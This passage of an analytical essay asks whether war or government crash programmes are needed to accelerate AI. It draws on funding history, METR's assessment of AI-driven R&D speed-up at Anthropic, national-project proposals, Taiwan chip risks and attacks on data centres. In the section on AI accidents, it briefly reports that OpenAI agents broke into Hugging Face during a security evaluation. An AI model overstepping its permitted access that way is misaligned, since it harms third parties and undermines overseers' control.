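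A crisis programme therefore seems to work best when the basic science already exists and it is easy to tell whether the product works. Microwave radar qualified, because British physicists had built a suitable source of microwaves before the American laboratory opened. So did penicillin, which had already cured mice. The atomic bomb was a borderline case, since physicists understood fission but nobody had yet built a working reactor. If the science is missing, a war is likely to move researchers to other work.

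### Have governments replaced war?

In principle, peacetime governments can do nearly everything for technology that war does. They have paid for projects larger than the one that built the atomic bomb, guaranteed a market for solar panels, and backed several vaccines knowing that some would probably fail. The exception is compulsion, which research may not need.

In practice the record is mixed. Presenting his book in Washington in 2006, Ruttan asked whether public support for commercial research could become an important source of new general-purpose technologies. By Fieldhouse and Mertens's figures, the US government's civilian research capital has averaged 3.9% of output since the Second World War, against 2.7% for defence. That suggests civilian research had overtaken military research long before Ruttan asked. But much of the civilian money went to NASA, which was created in response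 to Sputnik. After the moon landing and the deployment of the main nuclear missiles, Congress cut the budgets of NASA and the Pentagon, and total government research spending declined relative to the economy.

Health research, one of the exceptions Ruttan allowed, is the clearest case of real replacement, and its funding has grown for decades. Recent governments have also tended to protect civilian research when cutting spending to reduce deficits. Fieldhouse and Mertens (2025), in *The Social Returns to Public R&D*, found that defence research bore most of the research cuts, while civilian research largely escaped or even grew.

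Peacetime emergencies have a different weakness, which is that they end. The oil shocks of the 1970s led the United States to create an energy research agency and then a Department of Energy, with much larger research budgets, but political interest faded when oil became cheap again in the 1980s. In August 2025, less than five years after the first mRNA vaccines, the US government cancelled 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. The Cold War, by contrast, lasted longer than most technologies take to go from idea to product.

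The high returns on civilian research also suggest that the government has only partly taken over war's role. A government that had fully done so would keep funding research until an extra dollar earned about as much there as in other uses. If Fieldhouse and Mertens are even roughly right, the United States stopped far short of that point, so Ruttan's worry about what peacetime voters will pay for still has some merit.

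## Whether artificial intelligence has needed a war

Artificial intelligence is the technology most often expected to bring a Singularity, so its history is a direct test of whether a Singularity needs a war. The armed forces funded much of the field's research in its first thirty years, but a much smaller share of the work behind today's systems.

### Codebreaking and gunnery

Turing and Good discussed thinking machines while breaking German codes, but Turing had already worked out the theory of a general-purpose computer in 1936. The war's other contribution came from gunnery. A shell takes many seconds to reach a bomber, so the gunner has to aim at where the bomber will be. The mathematician Norbert Wiener spent the early 1940s at MIT trying to build a device that would predict the bomber's position, with money from the committee that Roosevelt later made part of OSRD. The device never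 went into service, but the work led Wiener to see gunners, pilots and guns as systems that correct themselves by measuring their own errors. He turned this idea into a general theory of control in *Cybernetics* (1948).

Other early ideas had no military purpose. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts published the first mathematical model of a network of neurons in 1943. In 1956 the Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500 for the summer workshop at Dartmouth College where the field got its name. The most impressive program there was the Logic Theorist, which proved theorems in logic. Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw had written it at RAND, which got most of its funding from the air force.

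Without military money, the ideas behind artificial intelligence would probably have appeared within a few years of when they did, but researchers would have had trouble finding a computer to test them on. Ruttan imagines a history in which nobody sells an electronic computer until 1960.

### ARPA and the cuts of the 1970s

In 1962 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider took charge of computing research at ARPA. He gave large grants to a few groups and let them choose their own problems. MIT received about $2 million in 1963, part of which went to Marvin Minsky's AI group, and similar laboratories developed at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon. ARPA also paid for Shakey, a robot that could plan its own route around a set of rooms. In 1968 its builders at the Stanford Research Institute published a method for finding the shortest path that video games still use.

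A computer that could run AI programs cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and the programs had no obvious customers. Civilian agencies supported some AI research, but on a smaller scale than ARPA, the Defense Department's research agency. Without ARPA's support, American AI in the 1960s would probably have been a branch of mathematics and psychology with little access to computers. That could easily have delayed the field by ten years.

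Military funding for AI then shrank during the Vietnam War. In 1969, as students protested against military research, Congress barred the Pentagon from funding research that had no direct connection with a military purpose. ARPA (DARPA from 1972) began asking AI researchers for practical results. It spent about $15 million over five years on programs that could understand speech, the best of which could handle about a thousand words, and declined to pay for a second round in 1976.

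Civilian funders also lost patience with AI. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a critical report for Britain's Science Research Council, and most British universities lost their support for AI. The military cuts therefore don't show that military money was especially unreliable, but they do show that a war can redirect the military's own research budget towards short-term needs, much as the Vietnam War took money from Ruttan's civilian programme for small businesses.

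### Strategic Computing

DARPA launched the next large programme, Strategic Computing, in 1983. It spent about $1 billion over ten years on faster computers and three demonstrations: a self-driving vehicle, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots and a system for managing naval battles.

The Cold War made it easier to get such a budget through Congress, but the immediate prompt was commercial. In 1982 Japan's trade ministry started a ten-year project to build "fifth generation" computers that could reason, and American officials feared that Japan would take over the computer industry. Britain responded to the project with a largely civilian programme. Competition over trade could therefore produce much the same reaction as a military rivalry.

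Strategic Computing never came close to general machine intelligence. Its vehicle could follow a road slowly in good conditions. But DARPA got speech researchers to test their programs on the same sets of recordings, which made it much easier to tell which methods worked. More than twenty years later, Geoffrey Hinton's students used one of those sets to show that neural networks could beat the older methods.

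Private investors had meanwhile invested heavily in expert systems, programs that followed rules taken from human specialists. One program saved the Digital Equipment Corporation tens of millions of dollars a year by working out which parts a customer's computer needed. But the market for the specialised machines that ran such programs collapsed in 1987, and many investors left. Ruttan's argument predicts this impatience. Without Strategic Computing, AI would have lost some good engineering, shared tests and a generation of graduate students, but probably none of the ideas that later systems depend on.

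### Neural networks

Today's AI systems descend from neural networks, which learn from examples by adjusting the strengths of connections between simple units. The US Navy funded an early neural network, Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, in the late 1950s. ARPA later put most of its AI funding into programs that manipulated symbols and rules, so military money may have slowed neural network research by making its main rival more attractive.

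In 1986 David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams published the best-known account of backpropagation, a method for working out how much each connection in a neural network contributed to an error. In the paper they thanked the US Office of Naval Research and a charity, the System Development Foundation, for funding. The charity's money came from the sale of a company that had split off from RAND after writing the software for SAGE, the air force's Cold War radar network.

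After that, the military played a much smaller part. Hinton moved to Toronto in 1987, partly because he disliked relying on American military money, and Canadian civilian agencies funded him for years when few others were interested. Kunihiko Fukushima had developed a network for recognising images at Japan's public broadcaster. Yann LeCun built a practical version at Bell Laboratories, and by the late 1990s banks were using it to read a substantial share of American cheques.

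Neural networks lacked computing power and data. Nvidia's graphics chips supplied the computing power. Video games and neural networks both need millions of similar calculations at once, so gamers had unknowingly paid to develop a suitable chip. In 2012 Hinton and two students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, trained a network on two gaming cards in less than a week and entered it in a contest to identify objects in photographs. Its error rate was 15.3%, against 26.2% for the best rival. Internet companies then hired most of the leading researchers, and in 2017 a group at Google published the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models.

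DARPA played a small part by giving a grant to Ian Buck, a Stanford student who made graphics chips do other kinds of calculation. Nvidia hired him to turn the idea into a product. Without the grant, Nvidia might have taken a year or two longer to see the opportunity.

The 2012 result depended more on the internet, because the contest used over a million photographs that people had put online. In Ruttan's imagined history the first browser appears twelve years late, so a similar collection of photographs might not have existed until the early 2020s, and the 2012 result would have come in about 2024. Slower computers might have added a few more years. A delay of ten to twenty years therefore seems a reasonable estimate for AI without military money, with twenty years as an upper limit, like Ruttan's other dates.

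### Ruttan's forecast

In his 2006 lecture, Ruttan predicted that productivity would grow more slowly as the military contributed less to American industry. He also doubted that private firms would reliably produce new general-purpose technologies. Growth in output per hour in American business did slow, from nearly 3% a year between 1995 and 2004 to only about half that between 2005 and 2019. But the slowdown had already begun when he spoke, which is early for an effect that should take decades to appear.

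His doubts about private firms have held up less well. DeepMind, a London company that set out in 2010 to build general AI, lost money for about a decade, first at the expense of venture investors and then of Google. OpenAI began in 2015 with donations and later raised billions from Microsoft. Ruttan didn't expect firms to be this patient, or to spend anything like what they now spend. Tom's Hardware (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, reports the four companies' plans for capital spending, most of it on data centres. The table compares this with the two great government projects, taking American output in 2026 as roughly $32 trillion:

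| Project | Spending in a year | US GDP that year | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, average for 1942–45 | $0.5 billion | About $205 billion | 0.24% |
| All of NASA, 1966 | $5.9 billion | About $815 billion | 0.7% |
| Four companies, 2026 | $725 billion | About $32,000 billion | 2.3% |

The companies' spending as a share of GDP is about three times NASA's at its peak and more than nine times the atomic bomb project's average. Even in its most expensive year, the bomb project used about 0.4% of GDP. After allowing for inflation, $725 billion would pay for about twenty such projects.

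The comparison makes the companies' effort look larger than it is in some ways. Part of their spending goes to warehouses and ordinary computing services, and some of it goes abroad. The spending also buys assets that the companies can rent out, while the bomb project had nothing to sell. Counting the construction of data centres is fair, though, because more than four-fifths of the bomb project's money went to the production sites at Oak Ridge and Hanford rather than to research.

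The timing of this investment matters more than its total. Hardly any of the money was available in 2012, when the decisive experiment needed only two gaming graphics cards. Investment grew as each generation of models did something useful or at least impressive. In this respect, AI has developed like the computer rather than the nuclear reactor.

Ruttan's best defence is that these firms arrived very late, after governments had paid for most of the academic research in the 56 years between the Dartmouth workshop and the 2012 contest. Ruttan thought that private firms did best when they could build on publicly funded research, as AI companies have done, so it would be unfair to count their success against him as if they had started from nothing.

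This defence upholds his claim that new general-purpose technologies need decades of public support, but it is a weaker defence of the claim that only the threat of war will get governments to pay. The Cold War supplied most of the American funding for artificial intelligence up to the 1980s. But over the next twenty-five years, when few investors believed in neural networks, Canadian public science funding and a telephone company did more than the Pentagon to keep the research going.

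A defender could add that AI hasn't yet proved itself. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said that AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three, a far smaller effect than electricity had. The companies developing the most advanced models also rely mainly on outside investment rather than revenue, so they depend on investors' confidence. If that confidence collapses as it did in 1987, Ruttan will look more prescient.

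### What happened in 2024

AI progress has recently sped up, so it is possible to look directly for a trigger. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards, which is roughly 90% faster. By a separate measure, the length of task that a model can complete, progress sped up by 40% in October 2024.

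Epoch AI links the change to reasoning models, which work through a problem in many written steps before answering. Developers train them largely by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. According to Epoch, the best scores have risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first such models in September 2024, against 6 points a year for other models.

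The dates don't match perfectly, since the index sped up five months before the first reasoning model came out. Epoch AI also warns that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. But three of the four measures Epoch AI examined showed a faster pace, and two separate straight lines fitted them better than a single curve. That looks more like the arrival of a better method than the smooth acceleration in Kurzweil's theory.

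No war or other disaster explains the change. The closest thing to an outside shock was the success of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, but ChatGPT was itself a product of AI research. Its success set off a race for customers and investment, the kind of everyday rivalry that Vinge thought would be enough to bring about a Singularity.

### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

If Good was right, AI systems should eventually speed up the research that improves them. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has promised to report when AI makes overall progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI was much help. In August 2026 it said AI was speeding up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. The private version of its report was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), giving a central estimate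 just below two and calling a figure above two plausible. In September the company's *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* still found no sustained doubling due to AI.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October and published its findings in November. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Most of the comparison period falls after the 2024 speed-up that Epoch found, so this would be a second acceleration.

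The estimated speed-up depends on the method and on which models are included. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before, but Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the change is much clearer when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. That may be why Epoch, which works with released models, still finds a linear trend since late 2024.

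Outsiders also can't check the strongest evidence, because the public version leaves out most of what METR found most informative. Anthropic said it removed this material to avoid helping competitors. It was also preparing to sell shares to the public, as NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes, and investors like fast progress. But METR takes no payment for its assessments, and its staff saw the evidence before Anthropic cut it.

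METR guesses that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). It is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models was not the cause. People still direct the work, mostly using AI as an assistant. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concludes that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold. She works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment.

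Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks METR gives AI too much of the credit. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas as well as to train the finished model, and a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy more of it. He uses a model in which

progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

where labour includes work by both people and AI. If labour and research compute both double, progress doubles too. Extra labour alone would have made it only 2^0.55, or about 1.46, times as fast. After allowing for this, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below half. His point is a good one, though a company that buys more computers because AI has made its researchers more productive is still responding to AI.

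### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

Even a true doubling wouldn't show that progress could keep accelerating by itself. Cunningham and colleagues describe a loop in which better algorithms make models more capable, more capable models add to the research effort, and more research produces better algorithms. They multiply the strengths of these three links. If the product is above 1, the acceleration sustains itself, which is the same condition as φ above 1 in Sandberg's model of knowledge.

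Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, so the paper sets the link from research to algorithms at 1. A 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to a model's score on the Epoch index, which makes the link from algorithms to capability 6.5. The product of these two links and the link from capability back to research exceeds 1 if each extra point on the index makes research more than about 15% more productive, because 1 ÷ 6.5 is about 0.15.

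The paper's rough estimate of the actual productivity gain is 9% per point. Claude's scores rose by 16 points from February 2025 to the release of Claude Opus 4.8. At the start of that period, studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster, and one found that it slowed them down. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff thought it made them about four times as productive. A 9% gain repeated 16 times also multiplies productivity by about four. To meet the 15% condition, they would have had to become more than nine times as productive.

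At 9% per point, feedback is useful but fades. A 1% improvement in algorithms eventually leads to another 0.56%, then 0.32%, then 0.18%, and so on, for a total of about 2.3%. Human researchers get more than twice the benefit from each improvement, but progress would still slow if the number of people and the amount of computing power stopped growing.

Both numbers are uncertain. The fourfold gain is probably an exaggeration, since people tend to overrate how much a tool helps them, and research includes much more than engineering. But the 9% is an average over a period when AI was becoming more useful, so the latest models may add more per point. By October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic staff claimed to be about twelve times as productive with the best unreleased model, double what they had claimed for an earlier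 model a few months before. That doubling would meet the 15% condition if the newer model scored no more than five points higher. However, the figures come from informal polls, which METR considers very weak evidence.

Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, another of the paper's contributors, wrote in a note for METR (2026) that they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They also listed reasons it might not last, such as shortages of data or of computing power for experiments. METR later saw no sign that such shortages would stop progress at Anthropic within twelve months, though it had changed its mind about them several times during the assessment.

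Money could eventually limit AI progress. The four companies' planned spending for 2026 is 77% higher than the year before. If it kept growing at that rate while the economy grew by 5% a year in cash terms, it would reach about 11% of American GDP in 2029. The United States last spent that share of GDP on its armed forces in the mid-1950s. Companies won't spend on that scale unless AI is bringing in enormous revenue by then. If it isn't, and progress still depends on buying ever more computers, Ruttan's question about who will pay in peacetime will apply to AI too.

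## What a war or an AI disaster would do to AI development now

Private companies already spend huge amounts on AI, so its development doesn't currently need a war to get funded. A war could still change the pace of development. Some people expect a war, or the fear of one, to bring in the government and speed AI up. Others expect a war to cut off the chips, power and buildings that AI depends on.

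### Calls for a national project

The best-known forecast of a government takeover of AI development comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his book-length essay *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), he predicts that by 2027 or 2028 the US government will have some kind of project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do complex intellectual work at least as well as people. He expects Congress to provide trillions of dollars for chips and power, the leading companies to merge more or less voluntarily, and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site. He suggests the companies might work for the Pentagon much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do.

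Aschenbrenner doesn't think this requires a war. He compares it to the spring of 2020, when American politicians went from playing down COVID-19 to spending more than 10% of GDP on it within weeks. He expects scientists and officials to gradually agree that AGI is close, and then something to frighten the US government, such as an AI system breaking into critical computer systems by itself. Proof that Chinese spies had got into the American AI companies might have the same effect. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) claims that they have "almost certainly" already got into all of the leading ones.

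This forecast doesn't support the view that a Singularity needs a war, because companies have nearly built AGI by the time the government steps in. Aschenbrenner also wants a government project more for control than for speed. He thinks startups can't protect their secrets from a foreign intelligence service, and that no chief executive should command what amounts to a weapon. He imagines officials debating whether to delay a training run by three months because the safety tests are unclear.

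Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, argues that Aschenbrenner's forecast of AGI by 2027 rests on assumptions that need more scrutiny. *An AI Manhattan Project is not inevitable* finds his premises about spending, capability and military importance believable but disputes that they lead to a government takeover. This objection seems right, since the United States buys its fighter aircraft and spy satellites from private companies without running those companies.

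In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. This was the first of 32 recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress*, which all twelve commissioners approved. The commission wanted the government to be able to sign multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies. It also wanted the Pentagon to give AI supplies a "DX rating", the highest priority under a system that makes American suppliers fill defence orders before others. It didn't say how much the programme should cost, and critics said it had little evidence that China was in such a race.

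The closest the government has come is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched a year later. His order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". *Trump Administration Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Boost Science through AI* (McKenzie, 2025) reports that officials also compared its scale to Apollo's. But the mission is mainly about using AI in science. The Department of Energy is to combine its supercomputers, data and AI models into one platform and apply it to at least twenty problems, in fields such as fusion and critical materials. The order doesn't merge any companies, make AGI a goal or set a budget.

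Rivalry with China has been enough to revive talk of a Manhattan Project, but not to produce a government budget on that scale. Ruttan would probably have expected this, since he thought only a serious threat of war would make politicians spend that much.

### How much a government could add

Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, estimate what a national project could achieve. They assume that the US government starts it, pools AI companies' chips, and spends the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or the space programme did at its peak. They put these shares at 0.4% and 0.8%, or about $122 billion and $244 billion a year.

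Three years of spending at the higher rate would buy enough chips for a hundred-day training run of about 1.2 × 10²⁹ arithmetic operations. Extending the trend in Nvidia's chip sales instead gives about 3 × 10²⁹. Berg and Ho settle on 2 × 10²⁹ by the end of 2027, which is around 500 times the largest run when they wrote and about two years ahead of schedule.

Little of this gain would come from extra money. By the second method, American companies were already on course to spend about $230 billion a year on AI hardware, nearly as much as the larger government budget. Berg and Ho think merging the companies' computing power would give the largest project four or five times as much as it has now, a gain of about a year. Much of the rest must come from using every chip for a single run, whereas companies also need chips for experiments and customers.

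Private spending has grown a lot since then. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* already noted that a budget of about $100 billion a year would only match the yearly commitments to Stargate, OpenAI's data centre venture. Four companies planned to spend $725 billion in 2026, three times Berg and Ho's larger figure. The table shows what government money would add to those plans. The last column assumes that the largest training runs grow fourfold every year, a rate Epoch AI has used in its projections, and that extra money buys a proportional amount of computing power.

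| Government budget | Amount per year | Increase over the companies' plans | Time gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP | $122 billion | 17% | 1.3 months |
| Space programme's peak share of GDP | $244 billion | 34% | 2.5 months |
| A trillion dollars | $1,000 billion | 138% | 7.5 months |

(The last row is only an example, because Aschenbrenner speaks of "trillions" without saying over how many years.)

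Even these estimates of the gains are probably too high. Factories can't make many more advanced chips at short notice, so part of the effect of a large government order would be to raise prices or take chips from private buyers. A DX rating would give the government's order priority, but it isn't binding on a factory in Taiwan.

The government's legal powers may matter more than its money. Berg and Ho calculate that their training run would need 7.4 gigawatts of power in one place, more than New York City uses on average. Very large power plants usually take about five years to build. The Defense Production Act lets the president direct industry for national defence, so the government could use it to reserve turbines for the project or requisition electricity from existing plants. A company could easily afford the new power plants, which might cost about $8 billion, but it couldn't requisition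 electricity.

A merger would also have drawbacks. It would end the companies' race for customers. Many of their researchers are foreign citizens, who would have trouble getting security clearance, and secrecy would stop the rest from learning from outsiders. Berg and Ho add that companies have to run smaller experiments before a very large training run, and those take time however many chips are available. For these reasons, a gain of about one year is more believable than two, and it would be a one-time gain, because the companies can only merge once.

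### Chips from Taiwan

Berg and Ho warn that the conditions that prompt a national AI project might include a war over Taiwan, which would make it harder for Nvidia to supply the project's chips. This threat to the chip supply is the biggest problem with the idea that war would speed up AI development.

Nvidia designs its chips, but the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all of its best ones. In *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Supply Chain in an Uncertain Era* (2021), the Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association estimated that Taiwan had 92% of the world's capacity for the most advanced logic chips, and South Korea the other 8%. TSMC has since begun making advanced chips in Arizona. But the first of Nvidia's leading AI chips made there, shown in October 2025, still had to go to Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins the processor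 to its memory.

Other parts of the supply chain are just as concentrated. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest patterns on chips, and it delivers only a few dozen a year. Three companies make almost all of the fast memory that AI chips need, and the two largest, SK Hynix and Samsung, are in South Korea, within range of North Korean missiles and close to any war over Taiwan.

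China could stop chip production in Taiwan with a naval blockade, without damaging a factory. Taiwan imports nearly all of its energy and gets a large share of its electricity from natural gas, of which it stores less than two weeks' supply. The factories might restart within months of the blockade ending, though even a short power cut would ruin some of the chips in production, and an advanced chip takes about three months to make.

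An invasion would probably do much more lasting damage. The 2021 study estimated that if Taiwan's chip factories closed for good, replacing them elsewhere would take at least three years and $350 billion. The money is less than half of what the four American companies planned to spend in 2026, so time would be the harder constraint. Three years may be optimistic, because TSMC needed more than three and a half years to go from breaking ground in Arizona to mass production, in peacetime and with its own engineers. A war could kill or trap many of those engineers, and every country would be trying to buy ASML's machines at once.

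The wider economy would suffer too. Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that a war over Taiwan would cost about $10 trillion, or 10% of world output, in its first year, and that a blockade would cost about half as much. The investors that AI companies rely on would have less money to invest and many other worries.

During a shortage, the chips that companies already have would keep working for years, and researchers could keep looking for better methods. To estimate roughly how much a war would delay AI development, suppose it stops all supplies of new advanced chips for three years. If the largest training runs would otherwise have grown fourfold a year, they would have grown 64-fold in that time. The US government could still pool the companies' existing chips and multiply the largest run by four or five. That run would be about 13 to 16 times smaller than it would have been in peacetime,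 or about two years behind.

This estimate leaves out production in Arizona and South Korea, which could reduce the loss. It also assumes that private spending would have kept growing at its recent pace, which is far from certain. But it counts only the size of the largest run, and experiments need chips too. In the formula that Tadepalli uses for Anthropic's research, a company with a tenth of the computing power and the same labour makes progress about 35% as fast.

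If a war over Taiwan frightened the government into a national project, the project would probably recover only part of what the war took away. As in the toy model where growth feeds on itself, the loss would delay a Singularity but not prevent it, as long as somebody rebuilt the factories. A cold war would fit Aschenbrenner's forecast much better, because the government would have a reason to spend and TSMC would still be delivering chips.

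A Taiwan war could also change which country leads in AI. China makes its own AI chips, though fewer and less advanced ones. If supplies from Taiwan stopped, American companies would still have a large stock of better chips but would lose most of their supply of new ones, while Chinese production could keep growing. China would also lose some imports, and its chipmakers rely on foreign equipment that would be very hard to replace. Nobody can say with much confidence which country would be ahead after three years.

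### Attacks on data centres

The 2026 war with Iran gave the first real evidence of what happens when an enemy attacks data centres. On 1 March, after American and Israeli strikes on Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone landed close enough to a third, in Bahrain, to damage it. The Uptime Institute, which studies data centre reliability, called this the first confirmed military attack on a major cloud provider, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*.

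AWS divides each region into at least three zones, each with its own power and one or more data centres, so that if one zone fails, the others can take over. The attack knocked out two of the three zones in the Emirates, more than the system could handle, and banks, a taxi and delivery service and several payment companies reported problems. According to WTOP News' *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026), an Associated Press report, the sites had guards, fences and cameras to keep out intruders but no protection against missiles.

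AWS lost a second zone in Bahrain in April. In September it said it couldn't restore access to its Bahrain region or to one of the three zones in the Emirates (Reuters, in The Times of Israel, *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*). It said its next update on Bahrain would come in early 2027. Most customers had moved their work elsewhere in time, but Markovic (2026) reports in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* that some data was lost permanently.

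The attacks didn't noticeably slow AI as a whole. The sites handled ordinary cloud computing for the region, and the disruption stayed local. The attacks have mostly affected plans for new data centers. The Emirates had been planning a 5-gigawatt AI campus, one of the largest outside the United States. Six people familiar with the project told Reuters that the government was quietly revising it, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). The options include spreading the buildings out, putting some underground and making them resistant to blasts, all of which would raise the cost. OpenAI was expected to take a fifth of the campus, but nobody had signed a lease more than a year after the announcement, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers*, which cites the *Wall Street Journal*. The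 war may not be the only reason.

Data centres in Texas are much harder for an enemy to reach than those in the Gulf. But a national project like the one Berg and Ho describe would put an enormous share of a country's AI chips on one site, where a single attack could do far more harm than the attacks on AWS did. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a country that saw a rival close to dominating AI would sabotage the rival's project, first with cyberattacks and, if necessary, by striking its data centres. If they are right, a national project might provoke an attack that stops it. Spreading the chips over many sites would make them safer, but training one model on all of them would be slower and harder.

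### After an AI accident

An AI disaster wouldn't necessarily destroy chips or factories, so its effect would depend mostly on how people reacted. Aschenbrenner expects a frightening demonstration to get the government involved and speed up AI development. A disaster could just as easily make companies or voters want to slow down.

The first real test came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a security evaluation. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI said it had paused part of the reinforcement learning for its latest models for two weeks. It also postponed its largest planned run of this kind, which it restarted on 28 August.

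In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the whole industry should slow down. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the companies' pace, and seeking cooperation between countries. Anthropic could do only the first on its own. Later that month President Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", but he and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would talk about AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue*).

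So the accident slowed the responsible company for a few weeks and had much less effect on anyone else. METR estimated that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled, and that estimate includes the weeks after Amodei's essay. Anthropic might have gone faster still without its safety concerns. But a company that slows down alone gives its rivals a chance to overtake it, which is why Amodei wanted coordination.

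The break-in was quite close to the kind of event Aschenbrenner thought would lead to a national project, but by October the government hadn't taken over or merged any of the leading AI companies. His forecast runs until 2028, so it could still come true, but this shock wasn't enough.

It was also a mild shock, since nobody died. Worse accidents in other technologies have had very different effects. In January 1967 a fire during a ground test killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1. NASA redesigned the spacecraft and didn't fly another crew for almost 21 months, but still reached the moon on time. In 1999 an eighteen-year-old volunteer, Jesse Gelsinger, died in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. Regulators halted trials, investors left, and the United States didn't approve a gene therapy for an inherited disease until 2017. Serious scientific problems also slowed the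 field, but no rival country was racing to develop the treatments first, so nobody had a strong reason to hurry.

Governments can also react differently to the same accident. After Chernobyl in 1986, Italy voted against nuclear power and closed its reactors, while France went on opening new ones until 1999. If one country restricted AI after an accident, companies elsewhere would probably carry on. But very few countries have enough chips to train the most advanced models, so an agreement between the United States and China could slow AI far more than two countries could have slowed nuclear power.

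The reaction would probably also depend on who caused the harm. American voters would be likely to demand restrictions if an American company's system accidentally did great damage at home, but if a Chinese system did the damage in an attack, they would be more likely to demand a better American one. A government might restrict companies while speeding up its own work. After the Second World War, the United States barred private companies from owning reactors until 1954, while the Atomic Energy Commission built bombs as fast as it could.

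A pause after an accident would usually delay AI development less than a war of the same length. If companies stopped training new models for a year but kept buying chips to serve their customers, they would have much more computing power when they resumed. They would have lost a year of experiments, but could make up some of the delay with larger training runs. After a war in Taiwan, companies would lack chips and have to wait for new factories before they could catch up.
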